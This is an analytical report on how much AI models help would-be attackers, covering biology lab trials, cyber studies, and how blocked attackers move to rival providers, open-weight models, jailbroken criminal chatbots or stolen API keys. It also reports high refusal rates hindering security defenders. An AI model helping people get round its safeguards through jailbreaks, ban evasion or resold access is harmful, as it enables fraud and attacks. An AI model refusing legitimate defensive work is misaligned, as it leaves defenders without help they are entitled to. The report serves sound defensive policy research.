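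Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, and 15 out of 100 succeed when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio. If the numbers were one and three, the ratio would rise to 3 but the difference would shrink to two points. Among 10,000 people who tried, the model would add 500 successes in the first case and only 200 in the second. A ratio on its own can therefore make a small change in risk sound large.

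### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

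The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using models. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

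The main outcome was finishing all three middle tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with models, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
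| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Each interval gives the range of true effects that fit the result reasonably well. All the intervals include a difference of zero, so none of these results is statistically significant.

The models may still have made a difference. On the main outcome, the data are consistent both with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models multiplying it by 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

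Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected models to raise completion from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. The interval for the measured difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points, which is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help beginners as much as predicted.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is well short of five, although they planned the analysis only after seeing the low completion rates.

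Other results suggest that the models gave some help. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and 21 of those stages were each reached by a larger share of people with models than without. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, and researchers who test many outcomes will find a few significant ones by chance.

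The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested materials sooner but were about as likely as people without them to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from video than from text.

The trial did not show that anyone in either group could build a virus alone. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and let participants do each task separately.

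A tiny earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result more favorable to the model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished a routine procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four successful participants in its group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

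### Written answers and attack plans

Beginners gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 who could program did longer tasks with one or the other. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

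Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, a large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the same figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an 80% success rate means odds of four to one. The interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain.

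Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, which means many novices failed to get the best answers out of the models or to recognise those answers.

On one long virology task, the two groups scored about the same. Missing instructions and some refusals make this result hard to interpret, but the researchers suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and understanding research, and a beginner who already has the right paper gains much less.

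*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Amazon study, in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The study compared people who used a model with people who used a search engine, some of whom revised their plans with a model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

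Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and uplift was smallest in biology. Amazon then added protections and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, so a model can give expert-level instructions without much improving a beginner's plan.

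The first comparison is more reliable, although the researchers say they balanced the groups by experience with AI, which isn't the same as random assignment. The second comparison has no control group that revised its plans without a model. People often improve a plan when they return to it the next day, so some of the gain may not come from using AI.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival's model, Kimi K3, in writing a plan to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the small sample and one extreme result make that conclusion weak. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

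### What trained scientists gain

For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, to write a complete protocol for a demanding procedure with a known virus. Graders checked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used the model, with its safeguards removed, made 4.3 of these errors on average. They did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet, but none wrote a complete protocol.

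Without a biologist, the model averaged 4.0 critical errors across five attempts. On this test, a doctorate seems to have added little to what the model could write alone. Anthropic also warns that even a perfect protocol would be hard for an expert to carry out.

A test of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, suggests that AI can sometimes make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic reported pairing six biologists with experts in using language models and asking the teams to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams.

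Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference to this task, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance a fifth of the time. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The generalists also had doctorates, so they were beginners only in the specialist field.

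In the same system card, Anthropic reports that the model gave more help with chemistry to users who knew more, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet alone.

### Fewer trials in hacking

Researchers can test hacking safely on practice networks, but the available studies are less conclusive than the biology trials. Most use "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. According to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), it is still unclear how much models improve people's performance on security tasks.

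*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person contest where skilled players wrote more detailed prompts and got better results. Novices wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks. This fits the logs that Talos recovered from attackers' computers. But a contest where everyone can use AI can't measure how much AI helps, because the skilled players would probably have won without it.

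Beginners seem to benefit from using models. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that an AI agent made it easier for a novice to start competing, mainly by giving the work a structure. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts became significantly better at spotting intrusions when they worked with a model, but that is a defensive task and differs from carrying out an intrusion. None of these studies shows whether a beginner with a current model could get into a well-defended network.

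### Why the results differ

The type of task explains the contrast between Hong's and Zhang's results better than the age of the models does. A model can supply most of a written answer, but in lab work the beginner still has to handle the pipette and notice when a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Model age can't be the main reason, because both studies relied heavily on the same mid-2025 generation.

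Comparing ratios also exaggerates the contrast between the two trials. Zhang's novices gained about 12 percentage points, and Hong's gained 13.6 points in growing cells. The ratios differ much more (about 3.5 and 1.25) because a similar gain is a larger multiple of a low baseline. Only 5% of the answers in Zhang's control group were correct, while 55% of Hong's control group could grow the cells. Growing cells was the task where models helped Hong's novices most, so the 13.6-point gain overstates how much models helped them overall.

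Newer models would probably help more. Four leading models came out while Hong's trial was running, according to an article by one of its organisers from METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. The organiser proposes running such trials about every six months. Models have advanced a great deal since mid-2025, especially as agents, so the trial is now better evidence of how hard the laboratory work is than of how much a current model would help.

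Extra time can matter as much as a better model. In Anthropic's protocol test, biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for an earlier group using Opus 4.5. Both groups had 16 hours to work, but the earlier group could spread them over four days instead of three. The groups were small, so chance may also explain the gap. Hong's participants had eight weeks but couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, both of which a determined attacker could do for years.

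An attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a trial. Hong's volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, while most of the people who answered Zhang's written questions had no financial reason to do well. A real attacker might persist for longer, but that wouldn't necessarily increase uplift, since a persistent person also achieves more without a model. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of Hong's model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so using the models more might not have helped.

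Trials with safeguards off measure how much a model could help someone who got past them. This is the right test for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it overstates the help an ordinary customer would get. Zhang's participants mostly used models with safeguards on, yet 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting round them. This is worrying, but some participants had experience testing models, and a safeguard may have had no reason to block many of the questions.

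### The people in Anthropic's biological cases

Controlled trials can't show who will attempt misuse outside the laboratory. In its September 2026 threat-intelligence report, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, several with state support. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines and medicines.

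The help these users received varied. One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a dangerous virus, but classifiers restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In two other cases, the classifiers let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were trained and studying new compounds.

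The cases show that trained scientists want this help and will disguise their location to get it. They are weak evidence about how many beginners want it, because Anthropic chose the cases as examples and didn't publish a count of everyone its classifiers had blocked. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, where it would naturally find scientists, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

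### Which trial would settle it

Beginners' gains are clearest in finding information, understanding it and getting started. It is less clear who gains more once the work becomes practical and the model makes mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could test this only for growing cells, and nearly all their participants were novices.

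A better trial would recruit both beginners and trained biologists, randomly give some people in each group access to a current model, and set everyone the same harmless laboratory tasks. Suppose the model raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 15% and the biologists' from 40% to 70%. The beginners' rate would triple while the biologists' rose 1.75-fold, but the biologists would gain more percentage points (30 against 10). If 1,000 beginners and 50 biologists attempted the work, the model would add 100 successful beginners but only 15 successful biologists. Deciding which group's uplift is more dangerous therefore also requires estimating how many people in each would try.

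The tasks would have to be easy enough for a reasonable share of the control groups to finish, or the trial would have the same problem as Hong's. Another group using the model with its normal safeguards would show how much of the uplift those safeguards remove. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Finding participants would be harder. According to METR's article, experts are more difficult to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new.

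## Whether blocked attackers move to other models

A trial can show how much a model helps the people who use it, but not what they would do if the provider refused them. Some would give up, and others would get help elsewhere. If everyone who was refused easily found help elsewhere, refusing them would achieve very little.

Suppose a provider blocks 100 fraudsters who each do $10,000 of damage a year with its model. Each would do $8,000 of damage a year with the next best model they could get, and $5,000 with no model. The block prevents $500,000 of damage a year if all 100 stop using AI, but only $200,000 if they all switch models. How much damage a safeguard prevents therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how much worse the alternative is. A provider whose model is far ahead of the others can prevent substantial harm even if every blocked attacker switches.

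Apart from going back to tools that don't use AI, a blocked attacker has four main options.

| Option | Money | Effort | Quality of help | Risk of exposure | Who can manage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider | Nothing, or a normal subscription | Minutes | Often similar | Another company keeps logs | Everyone |
| An open-weight model | Free to download, but the best ones need expensive hardware | Setting it up and keeping it running | Some months behind the best | Low, since no provider is watching | Skilled actors and technically able criminals |
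| A criminal chatbot | Usually tens to hundreds of dollars a month | Finding an honest seller | Unpredictable | The seller may keep records or cheat | Opportunistic criminals, some casual users |
| Stolen or resold access | Often less than the normal price | Finding a seller, or stealing it | The same as the original | The owner or provider may notice | Opportunistic criminals and skilled actors |

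### Another provider or a new account

Trying a rival's chatbot is so easy that even casual users will do it. One provider's safeguards therefore prevent less misuse if a rival with a similar model refuses fewer requests. Many of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied said DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models, so it was an obvious alternative for anyone ChatGPT refused.

Some attackers try a second model before the first one refuses them. Sophos describes a forum post about a hacker who used Claude in an attack on Mexican government networks and also tried to get information from ChatGPT. The FortiGate operator used at least two commercial AI services. These cases show that attackers can easily use several models, but not that a safeguard made any of them switch.

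A banned attacker can also return to the same provider under another name. In May 2026, Google reported that attackers were using software to register accounts and rotate between them automatically, which hid their identities and let them exploit free trials. Hughes and colleagues also saw forum members asking for help with getting round bans, as earlier members had asked about social media bans. A ban is probably a bigger nuisance to a casual user, who has to open a new account by hand, than to a group that automates registration.

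### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, noted that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2, and still wasn't as capable, so the lag was longer than the gap between the releases. But open-weight models were improving quickly, and a developer can't take one back once people have downloaded it.

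If open-weight models are six months behind a provider's models, the provider's refusal to help with a new kind of attack can delay people who are able to run an open-weight model by about six months. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws the attack would exploit. The refusal doesn't delay these people if open-weight models can already do the task well.

Lawfare judged that attackers couldn't ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself, but that such models were already speeding up experts' work. Blocked experts can switch to open-weight models more easily than beginners can, because they need a model less and can correct a weaker one's mistakes. Beginners rely on the model for skill, so they lose much more by switching to a worse one.

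Less skilled attackers may find this option easier in future. In April 2026, Sophos saw a forum member recommend Metatron, free software that runs a model on the user's own computer, studies information about a target's systems and suggests attacks. It requires no subscription and sends nothing to an AI provider. Sophos hadn't checked whether the tool works as described, and a beginner could still struggle to carry out the attacks it suggests.

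Attackers can also avoid paying for hardware. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told the Financial Times that criminals and state-backed groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there at the companies' expense, according to 龙玥's article *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* on a Chinese financial news site. This requires a break-in first, so it won't help casual users.

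### Criminal chatbots

Buying a criminal chatbot takes less work, because the seller has supposedly already dealt with the safeguards. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024), the first systematic study of these products, examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023 and identified 14 commercial services. It also found 198 publicly available projects, for a total of 212.

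The researchers traced these 212 products to eight underlying models. Some products sent a jailbreak to a mainstream model along with the customer's request. Others used "uncensored" models, which answer harmful requests without filtering. The researchers recovered 182 different jailbreaks. OpenAI's models were the most common target.

Many products relied on the same few models, so customers had fewer real alternatives than it seemed. Someone who left ChatGPT for a criminal product built on an OpenAI model was still using OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could disrupt many such products at once by blocking the jailbreaks they shared. It could not disrupt products built on open-weight models this way.

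The commercial services charged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at writing working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed. Most products were poor at making phishing websites. These results are mainly of historical interest because models and safeguards have changed a lot since 2023.

Buyers also risked getting nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other customers made similar complaints. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months, or roughly 200 to 300 monthly payments at its advertised price of €109. The revenue shows that people would pay to avoid refusals, but not that they received a useful model.

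The criminal AI market appears larger in 2026, but its sellers seem little more honest. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that most products still depend on jailbroken commercial models or adapted open-weight ones. Google found in February that Xanthorox, which its seller advertises as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers have kept using the name for products that share none of its code. Rapid7 describes many smaller brands as short-lived and some as scams.

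A few sellers offer more substantial systems. Rapid7 says professional systems can cost thousands of dollars, depending on the underlying model, the seller's reliability and how well the system works with other criminal tools. A scam company like the one behind Date Bait could probably afford that, but a teenager looking for fake nudes couldn't. States have little reason to buy from these sellers, since they can build their own tools and would have to trust a criminal with their plans.

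ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026), a June study of security incidents and dark-web discussions, concluded that attackers want a dependable model that follows instructions instead of refusing partway through a job. This suggests that refusals interrupt criminals' work often enough to send some of them looking for an alternative to mainstream chatbots. But the finding doesn't show what share of attackers left those chatbots, since many people who complain about a product keep using it.

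ReliaQuest, Rapid7, Sophos and Google all profit from alarm about criminal AI. Their evidence about this market comes largely from advertisements, and the advertisers also have reasons to exaggerate. Rapid7's remarks about hype and scams are therefore more convincing than its warnings. Sophos admits that it hasn't validated many of the claims it quotes.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals can also use a mainstream model through someone else's account or key. A key is a password that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. In September 2026, Google reported that a group it calls UNC6780 steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. SecurityBrief US notes that the group is better known as TeamPCP. Google also found a server with a control panel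 for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) examined how criminals make money from such thefts. Some run "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to the models. According to Tredger's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (2026), one mixer charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Its operators left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

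Paying that bill legitimately would have taken more than 16,000 monthly payments of $60, so Google's belief that the service needs stolen keys to make a profit is very plausible. Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents, the charges came from AI services that the victims hadn't been using and the thieves had switched on.

Other sellers offer discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙玥's account of the Hultquist interview. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. The buyer then loses access only briefly, while the seller has to find another account.

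A casual user can afford these prices but still has to find and trust someone selling stolen accounts, which may not be much of an obstacle. Sophos saw two newcomers to the underground markets advertise AI access, and both quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Account thieves probably face more legal risk than buyers. Two alleged members of TeamPCP were under arrest in Australia by early September, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026).

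A stolen account lets an attacker get round account bans, identity checks and country restrictions, and makes their activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. But it doesn't make the model more likely to write malware, so the buyer still has to get past its refusals. ReliaQuest found sellers asking $140 to $600 for "higher-trust" AI accounts, more than many ordinary subscriptions cost. Buyers may be paying for an account that is less likely to attract suspicion.

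Much of this trade may have nothing to do with attackers being blocked. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum members wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits. Someone who pays $6 for a $200 subscription may never have had a request refused. The growth of the trade is therefore good evidence that criminals value the leading models, but it does little to show that safeguards are driving them to steal access.

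### Who is put off by friction

This evidence could mean that safeguards mainly stop casual users. Anyone who plans to make a living from crime can afford at least one of the alternatives, and a skilled group can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Hughes and colleagues partly agree, writing that safeguards "cannot deter motivated attackers" and that providers also need other security measures.

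But they also think that even safeguards people can get round fairly easily add enough expense and trouble to stop criminals from building large operations on top of a chatbot. For example, someone might earn $300 a week selling AI-written junk, using a jailbreak that stops working every Monday. If finding a new one takes a day, a fifth of the working week is gone, and a $60 subscription to something more dependable would take a fifth of the week's income. A gang that steals millions of dollars would hardly notice losing the day or the $60.

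Motivation and budget both matter, and most criminals on open forums seem to have small budgets, so the second reading is believable for them. It is less believable for organised fraud, where a manager can pay one person to keep the chatbots working for 50 others. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or team up with AI specialists, which suggests that some criminals already divide the work this way.

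The Grok images show how much a small obstacle can matter to casual users. In 2023 a forum seller was already offering fake nudes for $1 each. When Grok began making sexualised images for free, users produced at least 1.8 million of women in nine days. At the forum price, these would have cost at least $1.8 million, and it is hard to believe that Grok's users would have paid that. Part of the surge came from publicity and from people copying each other, but having to find a seller and pay a dollar had apparently kept a great many people from doing this before.

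### Whether prices can measure safeguards

Hughes and colleagues propose tracking the price of fake sexual images, and they assume that it rises and falls with the strength of safeguards. If safeguards improve, sellers have to work harder and should charge more. If a popular model drops its safeguards, the price should collapse.

The prices of criminal AI tools are an attractive measure of safeguards because they are public and don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. But prices also respond to competition, demand, police raids and the quality of open-weight models. WormGPT cost €109 a month in 2023, while ReliaQuest found copycats in 2026 for $15 to $50. A likely explanation for the drop is that anyone can launch a copycat and customers have learned not to expect much. Weaker safeguards are a less likely explanation, because professional testers found that the leading models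 had become much harder to jailbreak by the end of 2025.

The price of stolen access would be even more misleading. It is lower than the legitimate price because the thief doesn't pay for the computing, so it mostly reflects how easy keys are to steal.

A better measure would compare the price of a forbidden product with that of the nearest permitted one. If a seller charges 20 cents to change the background of a photograph and $1 to undress the person in it, the extra 80 cents is a rough estimate of what the safeguards add to the price. Researchers would also need to count sales, because very effective safeguards might drive most sellers out of business and leave a few old advertisements whose prices never change.

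Researchers could test the measure on the Grok episode by looking up prices for fake sexual images in archived forum posts. Prices should have fallen in the first days of January 2026, when Grok was making similar images for free, and partly recovered after X restricted it. If prices didn't move, they probably aren't a useful guide to smaller changes in safeguards.

### Measuring displacement directly

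Providers could find out how many banned attackers reappear with other providers by turning the phone numbers, payment details and server addresses of banned accounts into scrambled codes and comparing them with their rivals' codes. If 300 of 1,000 banned fraudsters turned up at another provider within a month, at least 30% would have switched. The true figure could be much higher, because the comparison would miss anyone who changed their details, bought a stolen account or moved to an open-weight model.

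Measuring the harm that remains after a ban would be more informative. Providers have more suspicious accounts than they can review at once, so some fraudsters keep their access for weeks before review. A provider could review the less serious cases in random order while police and security firms recorded how many scam websites and complaints they linked to each account. If the fraudsters banned early did 40% less damage than those still waiting, that reduction would be the effect of the ban after displacement, however they had tried to continue. Equal damage in the two groups would mean that the bans had not reduced harm over that period.

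The same method would work for refusals. A provider introducing a stricter filter could first switch it on for a random half of its accounts. Outages are a cruder test, but they affect every attacker using the service at once, including those nobody has identified. If a popular chatbot failed for a day and the number of new phishing pages hardly changed, most phishers either had a substitute ready or didn't need one. But a short outage couldn't show what they would do about a permanent block, since they might wait for the service to come back.

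Researchers would need separate results for casual users, opportunistic criminals and skilled groups. A 40% average fall in damage could mean that every fraudster did somewhat less, or that the amateurs gave up while the professional gangs carried on as before.

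## How to divide defensive effort

When some blocked attackers carry on elsewhere, the defence that blocks the most misuse may not prevent the most harm. To compare defences, a provider can multiply five numbers for each class of attacker and add up the results:

harm prevented = sum over attacker classes of (number of attackers × chance of success × harm per success × share stopped × share not displaced)

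The first three numbers give the expected harm from each class without the defence. The share stopped is the fraction of that harm the defence blocks. The share not displaced is the fraction of the blocked harm that doesn't reappear through another model, account or tool.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 casual users misuse a model, each with a 10% chance of doing one unit of harm. Suppose 500 criminals also misuse it, each with a 25% chance of doing 200 units, as do ten skilled groups, each with a 50% chance of doing 20,000 units. The expected harm is 1,000 units from the casual users, 25,000 from the criminals and 100,000 from the skilled groups.

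The provider can add only one new defence. A basic filter would stop 80% of the harm from casual users, 40% from criminals and 5% from skilled actors. Investigating suspicious accounts would stop 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. But 10% of the blocked harm from casual users, 30% from criminals and 90% from skilled actors would then reappear elsewhere.

| | Casual users | Criminals | Skilled actors | Total |
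|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 126,000 |
| Filter, before displacement | 800 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,800 |
| Investigation, before displacement | 100 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 35,100 |
| Filter, after displacement | 720 | 7,000 | 500 | 8,220 |
| Investigation, after displacement | 90 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 6,590 |

The filter is more effective than investigation once displacement is included, although investigation looks more than twice as effective without it. Most of what investigation blocks comes from skilled actors, who have the most ways to continue, so 27,000 of the 30,000 units it blocked return. The filter mainly stops criminals, who are more likely to give up.

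The ranking is sensitive to the 90% figure, which nobody has measured for real attackers. If 80% of the skilled actors' blocked harm reappeared instead, investigation would rank higher, with 9,590 against 8,720.

The chance of a single catastrophe could also reverse the ranking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a skilled group causes a disaster of 10 million units. That adds 100,000 to the expected harm from skilled actors, and investigation comes out ahead by the same 9,590 to 8,720, even with 90% displacement. A 0.1% chance adds only 10,000. That is still enough if no other model could help cause the disaster, because then none of the harm is displaced, but not if the group can get equally good help elsewhere.

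If a beginner caused the catastrophe, as many people fear in biology, 10,000 units would be added to the harm from casual users, and the filter would come out ahead instead, by 15,420 to 7,490.

Providers use several defences at once, which reduces what each one adds. With the filter running, investigation would prevent another 4,968 units rather than 6,590, assuming the two catch people independently. The formula also leaves out what a defence costs and the harm it does to honest users. A provider should subtract that harm from what each defence prevents, then compare the results per dollar spent.

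### Attacks that scale cheaply

Defenders can also set priorities by starting with the attacks that ordinary people face. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, criticised the habit of imagining one victim and one attacker who will try everything. There were about two billion internet users, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered 1,000 to one, and most people never face a determined attacker.

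Ordinary people do face attacks that scale, such as mass phishing emails, where reaching twice as many people costs hardly any more. A targeted attack needs fresh work for each victim, so it is seldom profitable against an ordinary person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses pet names as an example. Knowing a dog's name might occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the information is worth.

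Targeted attackers also have to find suitable victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by the figures he cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

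Herley concludes that everyone needs protection from scalable attacks, but that defenders can neglect some targeted ones, especially where suitable victims are rare, hard to recognise and hard to profit from. He limits the argument to crime for profit, since a spy or a stalker may attack one person at a loss. He also accepts that defending against every attack can make sense for the most sensitive systems.

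The obvious objection is that AI can do the fresh work. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) predicted that personalised phishing would become as cheap as mass phishing. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argued more generally that criminals, who used to choose between attacking many people crudely and a few carefully, could use models to attack many people carefully. In a test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. It also found evidence of an affair that a blackmailer could have used. But the conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so some of these attacks weren't yet worth running widely.

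Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested the objection on about 7,700 people during a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic phishing emails, 10.0% for emails that AI personalised from public information, and 24.2% for emails that people personalised by hand. Each AI-personalised email cost about three cents.

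At that price, a criminal could write to all 10,000 people in Herley's example for $300. If the one profitable victim is worth $1,000, the criminal no longer has to identify that person in advance. But after the victim clicks, the criminal still has to persuade them and move the money.

Herley's rule therefore still holds, but it now applies to more attacks. Most people could once ignore personalised phishing, but it has become a scalable attack that everyone needs protection from. AI companies can't provide all of that protection. Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own computers, so no provider could have refused their requests or banned them.

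### Comparing the main defences

The table gives rough judgements based on the evidence so far, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Defence | Casual users | Opportunistic criminals | Skilled actors | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Stop most | Stop some, slow many | Slow them a little | Honest users whose requests look harmful |
| Monitoring and bans | Too numerous to investigate one by one | Work well against gangs with linked accounts | Can expose them, but many will continue elsewhere | Customers whose records the provider keeps |
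| Identity checks and trusted access | Stop most | Stop those without a convincing identity | Weak against front companies and stolen accounts | Independent researchers and small firms |
| Holding back the strongest models | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all | Delays them until they get a similar model | Everyone outside the programme |
| Sharing intelligence | Rarely worth the effort | Makes switching providers harder | Makes switching harder and warns victims | People wrongly identified as attackers |
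| Hardening likely victims | Does little against harassment | Stops many break-ins, fewer scams | Makes attacks slower and dearer | Software maintainers and system owners |

### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, while classifiers check requests and answers separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of both on requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login check. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% of the requests. With the outer safeguards removed for approved defenders, it carried out 2.0%, so the model's training alone blocked nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, carried out 95.0%.

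These defences take few resources to apply to millions of users. They work best on people who can't reword a request or repair a partial answer, as long as staff keep patching new jailbreaks.

The main drawback of filters is that they hinder people who defend computer systems, because testing a system's security looks much like attacking it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Even an accurate filter can block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose a provider receives a million security requests a day and 1% are malicious. A filter that blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones will block 8,000 malicious requests and 49,500 honest ones.

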